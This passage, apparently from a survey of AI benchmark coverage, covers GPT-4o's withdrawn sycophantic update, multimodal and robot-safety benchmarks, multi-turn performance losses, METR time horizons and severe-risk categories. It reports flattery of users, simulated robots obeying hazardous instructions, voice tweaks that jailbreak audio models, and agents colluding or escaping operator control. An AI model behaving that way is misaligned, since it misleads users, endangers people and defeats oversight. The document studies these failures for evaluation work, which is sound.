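Random assignment solves that problem, but it could underestimate how much AI emotional support benefits people who seek it out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which emotional support made up 43% of conversations among participants told to discuss personal matters, but less than 10% among those free to discuss anything. Researchers may therefore have to ask for emotional conversations to get enough of them to study. Yet, as the title indicates, people benefit more from this support when they have chosen it.

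### A gap that users found

Developers change their models faster than researchers can complete long studies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. The last was the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had run several kinds of tests on that update, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

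| Test before release | What it examined | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared question sets | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Too narrow and shallow to detect sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | The affected users were not malicious |
| Hands-on trials by experts | How the model felt to use | Sycophancy was not on the list of things to check, and the experts' unease did not stop the release |
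| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | People often like agreeable answers |

The trial with users was a second-level test because it measured how real people reacted, but the reaction it measured was approval. The update's training had also used a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. The trial measured ratings too, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against the same kind of feedback used to train it. A favourable result was therefore weak evidence that the update was good for people.

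Testing the update's changes separately did not help either. The changes included better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The trial by Kirk and colleagues later found the same weakness in first impressions. The mistake was more serious because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 of them, but a trial with 10,000 people would be expected to include only one case, which would probably go unnoticed.

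After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process, and the company acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

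OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly. Their comments could reveal problems that don't show up in thumbs-up ratings, although people who volunteer to test software may not be the ones most likely to become dependent on it.

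## Coverage of images, sound, video and physical action

Most AI benchmarks test text, and Eriksson and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that most criticism of benchmarks concerns text too. The 2023 map by Weidinger and colleagues included almost no tests of generated sound or video. Catalogues from 2026 list hundreds of tests beyond text, but in most of them a model receives a picture or a recording and gives a short written answer.

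### Images

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) compared image benchmarks with what people ask for when they upload an image to a chatbot. A language model sorted 42,617 Microsoft Copilot conversations from August and September 2024 into ten capabilities, such as recognition, reasoning and code generation. The researchers based the list on categories in earlier benchmarks and revised it against real conversations. They then split 253 benchmark papers from a survey of the field into 1,173 tasks, of which 866 used still images and were narrow enough to label with the same ten capabilities.

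About three-quarters of the conversations needed more than one capability, so Ye and colleagues compared pairs:

ratio = share of benchmark tasks that need the pair / share of conversations that need the pair

| What the request needs | Share of conversations | Benchmark tasks (of 866) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
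| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Code generation and reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |
| Code generation and recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |

Coverage is strong for tasks where the answer is a label, a number or a caption, but thin where people want a finished product, such as a working web page built from a sketch or a report written from photographed notes. The five coding tasks involve only reading or lightly editing code, for example to redraw a chart.

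The ratio measures relative neglect, so the figure for writing would fall if somebody published a thousand new recognition tasks. Other benchmarks also provide some of the missing coverage. Two annotators judged that only 30% of a sample of 200 conversations needed the image, and an ordinary coding benchmark is partly relevant to someone who photographs a programming problem. A more serious limit is that none of the ten capabilities concerns safety, so the map cannot show whether anyone tests how models respond to dangerous or private images.

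### Sound

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 67 benchmarks for language models that accept sound, released between January 2024 and June 2026. About 45 test perception, such as recognising an instrument or a speaker's mood, and 37 test reasoning. About 14 test safety, mostly by trying to trick a model into answering harmful requests. Six cover privacy, for instance whether a model transcribes what bystanders say, and four cover authentication, such as spotting a cloned voice. A benchmark can count towards several of these totals.

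This list omits *AHELM* (2025), which combines existing and new datasets to cover ten aspects of audio models, including bias, fairness and toxicity. The sparse columns may therefore be slightly fuller than they look.

A good speech benchmark needs more than a text benchmark read aloud, because speech also carries the speaker's accent, age and mood, along with background noise. Suppose a health service wants to know whether its automated telephone line treats callers from Glasgow and London equally well. A text test could include Glaswegian words but not Glaswegian pronunciation, and a single synthetic voice would test only one accent. The service would need many speakers of each accent to record the same requests. The two groups should also be similar in age, sex and recording quality, or those differences could explain the result.

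A lower score for one accent could mean that the model misheard the speakers, or that it understood them and treated them differently. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) separates comprehension from safety by first checking whether the model understood a request. It also measures how much less safe the model is when requests are spoken rather than written. For example, if a model refused 90% of harmful requests in writing but 72% of the same requests in speech, its refusal rate would have fallen by a fifth.

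A speaker's voice can affect how a model responds. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which models' clinical decisions depended partly on cues such as how old the patient sounded. In another study they cite, changing the speed, pitch, emotion or accent of a harmful spoken request made models more likely to comply. A written test would have missed both effects. Yet only four of the 28 benchmarks they list from the first half of 2026 test fairness.

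### Video and mixed input

Counts of video tests are harder to find. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several modalities, gives a partial list of six prominent sets of video questions, which test models on the order of events, first-person footage and clips of various lengths. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, argue that video tests often depend on a few moments and leave out the soundtrack, so they mostly test vision.

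Tests that combine image, sound and text are even scarcer. *OmniEval* (2025) describes them as few and often narrow in their scenarios, tasks and languages. Li and colleagues want more tests of whether a model can reconcile its inputs. Separate tests of hearing and vision would not reveal, for instance, that a model reports the sound of breaking glass while the video shows the glass intact.

### Reading an image and making one

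A model that reads images and a model that makes them need different tests. Evaluators can often write an answer key for questions about an existing image. But many different pictures could satisfy a request for three cups on a table, so the evaluator has to judge whether the result follows the request and looks right. Evaluators also have to check generated images for harms, such as fake images of real people.

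The word "multimodal" doesn't make this difference clear, just as it didn't make clear that *Bench-2-CoP* included text-only geometry questions. Ye and colleagues left image generation out of their comparison, so their 253 benchmark papers can't show how well it is covered. *Modality Maturity Index* describes three tests of mixed input (OmniBench, WorldSense and OmniMMI) that score only written answers.

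At least six of the 67 audio benchmarks judge how a model's spoken reply sounds. Five use software to predict how natural the voice would sound to listeners, and S2S-Arena compares replies to decide which is better. S2S-Arena also showed that models are worse at producing an appropriate tone of voice than at understanding one, so a good score for understanding speech is weak evidence about the quality of a model's speech output.

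### Does the test need the picture or the sound?

A benchmark can contain thousands of recordings and still mostly test text. One question in MMAU, a popular audio benchmark, asks for the source of "the moo sound", which a model can answer without hearing anything. Evaluators can check for this problem by removing the sound or image, running the test again and calculating how much of the score remains:

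retained share = accuracy without the sound / accuracy with the sound

Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with eight audio models on three benchmarks in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*. The table gives their average results. The last column is calculated after subtracting the score that guessing would earn, about 25%, from both accuracies.

| Benchmark | With sound | Without sound | Retained share | Retained share above chance |
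|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 72% | 42% |

Luck explains much of the score that models retained without the recordings, but they still kept between 29% and 45% of their advantage over guessing. The problem also varies by subject. In MMAU-Pro, removing the recording lowered scores by 25 percentage points on questions about speech and only 3 on questions about other sounds, but a coverage matrix would mark both subjects as covered.

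Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into pieces and concluded that only 3% to 4% of the questions that needed sound needed the whole clip. That figure is probably too low, because they counted a question as not needing the whole clip if any one piece led to a correct answer. A model that guessed independently on a four-option question, once for each of five pieces, would have a 76% chance of being right at least once.

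Image tests have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models of the time on six image and video benchmarks. Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, though this again includes lucky guesses. Luck is less likely to explain the result of a further experiment, in which they trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, this model beat both the leading image models and the average radiologist. It could work out many of the answers from the wording and structure of the questions.

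GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment. Evaluators who announce the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 522 questions about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The answers depend heavily on the images and videos. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%. Models had to write their own answers, which makes lucky guesses much less likely than in multiple-choice tests.

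Passing the check shows that the pictures matter, but not that the benchmark measures what its makers intended. Guo and colleagues wanted to test intuition and rejected questions that depended purely on perception. Yet they attributed 53% of the models' failures to errors about things visible in the picture, so the benchmark may test careful looking as much as intuition.

Some weak benchmarks can be repaired. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a model on a benchmark's text alone to find questions that can be answered without the images. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding with many questions built from templates, revisions guided by this method cut the score of a model given no images from 44.7 to 32.0. On MMMU, a set of questions that draw on academic knowledge, the method was no better than deleting questions at random, perhaps because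 models know the answers without relying on patterns in the wording.

### Robots and simulated bodies

An *embodied* system acts through a robot or a simulated body. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for embodied systems and for world models, which predict how surroundings will change. It excludes simulators without tasks and datasets without scoring rules. The total covers more than physical action, because a world model can predict how a cup will fall without taking any action itself.

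Many of the best-known benchmarks are simulations, often set in homes. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), LIBERO's tests are still the most widely used simulated tests of robots that handle objects on spoken or written instruction. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026) describes six simulated benchmarks in some detail, three of which centre on household activities or kitchens. These examples are too few to estimate what proportion of the 160 is household simulation.

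Tests on real hardware are much less developed. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that no large public benchmark tested general-purpose robots across varied real settings. Researchers had begun to offer alternatives, such as contests that took the entries that did best in simulation and ran them on a real robot, and services that ran other people's software on shared machines. The RoboDojo benchmark has since combined simulated and real tests.

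Simulation lets researchers repeat a task thousands of times and change one condition at a time. To check whether the scores predict real performance, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends running the same systems in simulation and in the real world. One measure is based on whether the simulator ranks the systems correctly. If robots A, B and C succeed at 80%, 60% and 50% of real tasks, but C ranks ahead of B in simulation, then B and C each have a ranking error of 10 points, the difference between their real success rates. A has no error, so the average is 6.7 points. A low average error supports relying on the simulator's rankings only for the kinds of robots and tasks compared.

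### Two tests of household safety

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, tested whether a simulated household robot would carry out dangerous instructions. Of the 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous and 300 are harmless ones for comparison. The hazardous tasks have three forms:

- 300 give direct instructions, such as breaking a vase.
- 100 express the same danger at several levels of abstraction, from "causing an explosion hazard" to putting eggs in a microwave.
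- 50 hide a risk in a longer job. The robot might have to cook a potato and water a plant, and remember to turn the burner off promptly.

Yin and colleagues tested nine agent designs, each with GPT-4 and three open models. With GPT-4, the most cautious design refused only 10% of the direct instructions, and six of the nine refused none. On the longer jobs, their summary lists 50% as the best safe completion rate, but their results table includes a design that reached 70%.

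A low rate of harm sometimes reflected poor ability rather than caution. One design, CoELA, never refused a direct instruction, yet it completed at most 16% of those tasks because it was bad at carrying out plans, so a more competent version could be more dangerous.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead tests ordinary chores in which dangers emerge along the way. A robot that has to put an apple on a plate may open the cupboard and find the plate dirty. If it wipes the plate after putting the apple on it, the final scene looks safe even though the order was wrong. The benchmark therefore checks safety during the task as well as at the end. It has 161 scenarios with 388 risks, and every model safely completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. The table shows three of the open models, tested with a general reminder to consider hazards.

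| Model | Completed | Completed safely | Precautions met before a risky step | Precautions met after a risky step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4% | 32.3% | 18.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 53.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 57.8% | 23.6% | 16.0% | 78.9% |

All three were much better at clearing up a danger, such as turning off a stove, than at preventing one. Asking models to list the risks before planning improved their safety by 9.3% on average but lowered task completion by 9.4%.

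Lu and colleagues attribute most failures to models not noticing risks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a later, larger set of tests in which many agents noticed hazards but still failed to plan or act safely. The tests differ in tasks and models, so both explanations could be right.

The original scores from both benchmarks are too old to be a reliable guide to current models. Yin and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4, and Lu and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *EMBGuard* (2026) reuses 59 IS-Bench tasks but has a model judge whether each proposed action is safe, so it does not provide newer completion rates.

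Neither test used a real robot, nor did the four other embodied safety benchmarks that Lu and colleagues compared with theirs. Broader maps can hide this gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* puts physical harm by robots in the same category as unauthorised contracts and malicious software add-ons, so a benchmark marked as covering that category may not involve robots at all.

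### Why these tests cost more

Speech tests are harder to create than text tests because they need speakers, recording equipment and the speakers' consent. Publishing film clips or music usually requires the owners' permission. Voices also carry personal information, and Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models inferred people's health and social status from short recordings. Privacy rules prevented Ye and colleagues from releasing the conversations they used to build their map, so other researchers cannot turn the requests in them into test questions.

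Writing questions and grading answers also take more labour. Guo and colleagues' annotators wrote 3,466 questions, but three rounds of review removed all but 522, often because the questions were ambiguous or tested only perception. Automated judges could make grading spoken replies cheaper, but Luo and colleagues cite evidence that audio models judge tone and other vocal qualities very differently from people. Cost can also limit the checks on a finished benchmark. *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of medical audio, measured how three models did without the sound but left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of this check to save money.

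Real robots need space, maintenance and people to supervise them, as *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) explains. They also wear out and their surroundings change, which makes scores recorded months apart difficult to compare.

Simulators avoid most of these costs but introduce errors. Fluids, soft objects and close physical contact are still hard to model. The simulator behind SafeAgentBench has no "wet" state, so it cannot confirm that a robot has poured water on something. It also produces accidental collisions that can make a sound plan fail. Yin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge the written plans as well, but the two methods can give very different results. One agent completed 36% of the direct hazardous tasks according to the simulator and 17% according to GPT-4.

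These limits also affect which dangers are tested. Lu and colleagues dropped risks that were very rare or difficult to simulate. Among the hazards they kept, slips, breakages and sharp objects appeared least often, although all three are familiar causes of injury at home.

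## Coverage of conversation, tool use and long tasks

Researchers are building more benchmarks for conversations, software tool use and projects that last for days, but most still provide complete instructions at the start and score only the result. Because early steps in these tasks affect later ones, some mistakes show up only in a test that follows each step. For example, if a household robot wipes a plate after putting an apple on it, the final scene looks fine even though the robot did the steps in the wrong order.

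### How much testing is multi-turn

The share of tests that involve more than one message is hard to estimate. *Benchmark Explorer*, an online catalogue of multi-turn benchmarks, lists more than 85 from 2018 to 2026 but does not count single-turn tests for comparison. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes single-turn evaluation as long dominant. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a shift towards multi-turn tests of agents. Both papers describe a trend, which is weaker evidence than a measured share.

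A long list of conversational benchmarks can exaggerate how much they cover. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, observe that most multi-turn tests consist of separate small tasks. For example, a user asks for a poem about Rome and then for a shorter version, and the evaluator can grade each reply separately. Real users often leave out something important and add it later, so the model has to combine facts from several messages. *TurnWise* (2026) adds that many conversational benchmarks cannot show whether a low score comes from the conversation or from a general weakness at the task. Models are also reaching the top of the scale on older tests such as MT-Bench.

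### The same task in one message or several

Laban and Hayashi separated the effect of conversation by giving models the same task in different forms. In one example, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the multi-turn version, the first message contains only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready, and later messages supply the facts one at a time. A model that answers before receiving the fact about melting will calculate three hours and must then correct its answer.

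They prepared 600 such instructions for six kinds of task and tested 15 models, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no more facts to reveal. The model could therefore make several attempts, which should have helped it. A third version listed all the separate facts in a single message, to check whether splitting the instructions had made them harder to understand.

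The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original instruction | Facts listed in one message | Facts spread over messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
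| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, listing the facts in one message preserved about 95% of the original score. Spreading them over several messages reduced the score by 39% on average. Laban and Hayashi also describe a fall from 90% to 65%. This sounds smaller because it compares overall scores, while the 39% averages the proportional losses on the six tasks.

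They ran every instruction ten times in each form, so they could also measure how much the results varied:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that solves a problem in six of ten runs, scoring 100 for each success and 0 for each failure, averages 60. Its aptitude is 100 because it can solve the problem, and its unreliability is also 100 because it often fails. Moving from one message to several lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. A benchmark that runs each conversation once would not distinguish lower aptitude from higher unreliability.

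Repeating every fact in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 59.1 in conversation, and 76.6 in conversation with the final reminder. In a smaller trial with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and Hayashi think they have underestimated the losses in real use, because their simulated users never change the subject and always supply every fact. But they concede that revealing facts one at a time can seem unrealistic. Public chat logs contain minor omissions about as often as severe ones. The experiment is good evidence that the weakness exists, but the size of the losses depends on the simulated users' artificial way of talking.

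### Newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran 627 instructions from the same benchmark on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o 19, DeepSeek V3.2 21 and Qwen3-14B 22. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less, so the single-turn ranking was a poor guide to which model would lose the fewest points in a conversation.

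These losses are in points, so they are not comparable with the 39%. GPT-4o appears in both studies, so it allows a rough comparison. Its average loss over the six tasks was 28 points in the original study and 19 in the later one. The later procedure therefore seems to have been easier, which may explain some of the apparent progress since 2025.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible cause is the model's own earlier replies, which it rereads before each new answer. Li and colleagues replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model produce its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. It raised scores for tool calls by 22 points and lowered those for code by 13, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own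 Words?* (2026) also found that mathematics scores partly recovered without the earlier replies, and described how a detail that the model invents in one reply can corrupt all the later ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but communication with the user breaks down. They reduced the losses by adding a component that rewrites a user's messages as explicit instructions. If they are right, a developer could fix much of the problem without a better model, but would first have to find it, and a single-turn test wouldn't reveal it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests models on questions that require several linked facts. One model led another by 5.1 points when given complete questions but had no lead in conversation.

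Coverage is thin partly because conversations are hard to turn into tests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) explains that each new kind of task needs its own conversations and labels, and that a prewritten conversation cannot react to what the model does. The number of possible paths also grows with every message, so evaluators struggle to define a correct one and often ask another language model to judge.

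### What agent benchmarks test

The best-known agent benchmarks concentrate on coding, using websites and calling software tools. A program can usually check the result by running the code, inspecting the website or comparing the tool calls with a list. Besides SWE-Bench, examples include WebArena, which sets tasks on websites, and ToolBench, which offers more than 16,000 connections to online services. GAIA combines reasoning, tool use and several modalities in 466 tasks.

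Evaluations less often measure the abilities that help an agent complete long tasks. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) observes that most agent benchmarks score final outcomes without examining how agents choose tools or retain information. An agent that reads a file nine times because it keeps forgetting the contents can get the same score as one that reads it once, even though it costs more to run. *LoCoBench-Agent* measures retention and efficiency in software projects, over conversations of up to 50 turns.

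Few tests measure whether agents ask for clarification, because the instructions are usually complete and leave the agent nothing to ask. *ToolTurns* (2026) criticises ToolBench on this point and introduces a large test in which agents must seek missing details and respond to follow-up requests.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user whose manner changes during the conversation. The user may describe a fault clearly or vaguely, and may offer a correct explanation, a wrong one or none. Wu and colleagues based the pattern of changes on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. On a given task, the user's manner changes in the same order for every agent, and the software's tests run after each turn.

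Their main score rewards an agent for finishing early:

score = (K + 1 − k) / K if every test passes, and 0 otherwise

K is the number of turns allowed and k is the number used. With eight turns allowed, a repair on the first turn scores 1, one on the third scores 0.75 and one on the eighth scores 0.125. A turn in which the agent edits no code counts as half a turn, so a clarifying question lowers the score less than a failed repair does.

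Which agent did best depended on how many turns were allowed. Among 11 agents, Claude Fable 5.1 repaired the most faults in one turn (31.9%), and GPT-6-Astra repaired the most by the eighth (81.9%). Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between and ranked first on the score that penalizes extra turns, where Astra ranked fourth. With only 72 tasks, Astra's 81.9% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so a new set of tasks could easily change the exact order. But the difference between results from a first attempt and a full conversation is much too large for chance to explain.

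A user who suggests the wrong cause gives the agent a chance to recover from a mistake, but *UserSWE* doesn't report recovery as a separate score. To find the damaging step, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with complete instructions, and blanked out one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, removing a single reply improved the result. This helps locate the mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model could have noticed and corrected it unaided.

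Consistency needs repeated runs, which multiply the cost. Suppose an agent processes a refund correctly 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it handles eight refunds in a row correctly is 0.8⁸, or 17%. A shop would want to know the second figure, but a benchmark that reports average success provides only the first. Agents also increasingly work in teams, and *Evolutionary Perspectives* notes that most benchmarks test one agent alone. (Tests of agent safety are a separate group.)

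### Which jobs the tasks resemble

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to a US government database of occupations. They used a language model to sort a sample of 10,288 tasks, and people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with it about 90% of the time. Sampling kept three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop), which supply two-thirds of all the tasks, from dominating the results. Computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, was by far the most heavily tested field. Management supplied 1.4% of 19,179 examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do 88% and 70% of the work in those fields on computers. There are more examples than sampled tasks probably because most tasks matched more than one field and counted in each. Wang and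 colleagues also found very few tasks that involve dealing with other people, and they suspect that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to describe and verify.

A second map, Hudson's (2026) *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 benchmarks from a website of published model scores to 41 work activities in the same government database. Processing information and making decisions had the most benchmarks, while physical and managerial activities had none. Physical work is missing because a website about language models will omit most benchmarks for robots. The lack of management benchmarks is more informative, because Wang and colleagues started from agent benchmarks instead and also found only a few management tasks.

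### METR's time horizon

Counting tasks by occupation doesn't show how large a job an agent can finish. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, introduced a measure of this in March 2025. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs.

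To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use to relate ability to difficulty, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

An invented suite has ten tasks that take 15 minutes, ten that take one hour, ten that take four hours and two that take 16 hours. A model solves nine, seven, three and none of them, respectively. With h = 1.9 hours and β = 0.83, the values that make these results most likely, the curve predicts success rates of 92%, 68%, 29% and 7%, close to the observed 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%. For someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time, the same curve gives a limit of only 35 minutes.

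Now suppose a stronger model solves all ten of the 15-minute tasks, nine of the one-hour tasks and eight of the four-hour tasks. The next table shows how each model's estimated horizon depends on the two longest tasks.

| 16-hour tasks solved | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 1.9 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 of 2 | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 2 of 2 | 4.2 hours | about 140 hours |

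The weaker model's success rate crosses 50% between two groups of ten tasks, so its estimate is fairly stable. The stronger model succeeds on most tasks of up to four hours, so its 50% point depends almost entirely on the two longest tasks. If it solves both, the suite doesn't show where its success rate falls to 50%. The 140-hour estimate is then an extrapolation from three failures on shorter tasks, any of which could have been bad luck.

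METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the measurement was extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated its tasks. This estimate supports the claim that the model can finish tasks of several hours, but it can't show whether the next model is twice as good.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection, that human time reflects differences between people as well as the difficulty of the task. A job may take longer because the person is new to it. They instead count the steps in an agent's work, though this requires a language model to divide the work into steps. Human time is easier for an employer to interpret, as long as the people METR timed resemble those who would otherwise do the job.

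### Why long tests are scarce

Measuring a time horizon requires human baselines, which take more labor to collect as tasks get longer. Having three people attempt each of thirty 16-hour tasks takes 1,440 hours, or 36 forty-hour weeks. The people must also have the right skills, and some will give up or make mistakes.

Long agent tasks cost more to run than short conversations. Laban and Hayashi simulated over 200,000 short conversations for about $5,000, or roughly 2.5 cents each. An agent on a long task may call a model hundreds of times and need its own copy of a website or software project. To measure consistency, evaluators must pay to run each task several times.

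High costs lead to small samples. In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, WebShop has 12,251 shopping tasks, while MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning projects, has 82 and the Remote Labor Index, built from freelance projects, contributes nine. If an agent completes five of ten long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Running the same ten tasks again reduces the noise from variation between the agent's runs, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

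Long tests can also become obsolete quickly, because a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. This example is simplified, since real agents can correct some of their mistakes.

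ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a system must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, went through most of this cycle within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The test can therefore still distinguish between the leading models on the standard set-up, but it can't measure further improvement on the adapted one. The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores also shows that an agent benchmark tests the surrounding software along with the model.

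Changing a test's format may not keep it useful for longer. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) found that benchmarks with open-ended questions were no better than multiple-choice ones at continuing to distinguish between models. It also found that a benchmark's popularity made no significant difference once it accounted for the benchmark's age.

Hudson's ranking system handles saturation by giving each benchmark a weight:

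weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is how new those models are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. HumanEval, an early coding test, loses weight as the best models approach full marks, while agent tests such as SWE-Bench still separate them in 2026. But the formula also gives less weight to benchmarks that few developers run. In Hudson's example, a test with excellent discrimination (0.9), low coverage (0.2) and low recency (0.3) gets a weight of 0.054. Long tests are expensive enough that many will have low coverage, so this kind of ranking could give them very little weight even when they are the best at telling models apart.

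## Coverage of severe risks

An agent that can work alone for hours can also do serious damage in that time. The most severe risks fall into three groups. *Misuse* means a person uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to build a weapon. *Loss of control* means a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct it. The third group is harm that several agents cause together, as when pricing agents collude to keep prices high. The general-knowledge exams in *Bench-2-CoP* barely cover these risks. Benchmarks designed for safety cover far more, but they mostly test familiar failures in artificial settings.

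### Known and unknown risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorts 210 safety benchmarks with the *Rumsfeld matrix*, a tool from risk management. The matrix classifies each risk by whether evaluators are watching for it and whether they understand how it arises.

| Cell | Watching for it? | Understand it? | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | ToxiGen measures how often a model produces well-documented kinds of toxic text | 170 |
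| Known unknowns | Yes | No | One benchmark measures how further training changes a model's safety | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | CARNOVEL tests driving software in scenes unlike its training data, a weakness that engineers know well but safety tests seldom cover | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | LLMArena had agents interact and revealed harmful behaviour that nobody had predicted | 2 |

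Most of the benchmarks (81%) cover known knowns. The tests are also rigid, as 89% use a fixed set of inputs and 68% consist of single-turn exchanges. Only 34% include a list of the risks they leave out.

The matrix shows how familiar the tested risks are, but not how serious. The researchers count any effort to reduce harm from AI as safety, including work on bias and privacy. The 170 could therefore include both a test for offensive language and a test for help with a known chemical weapon.

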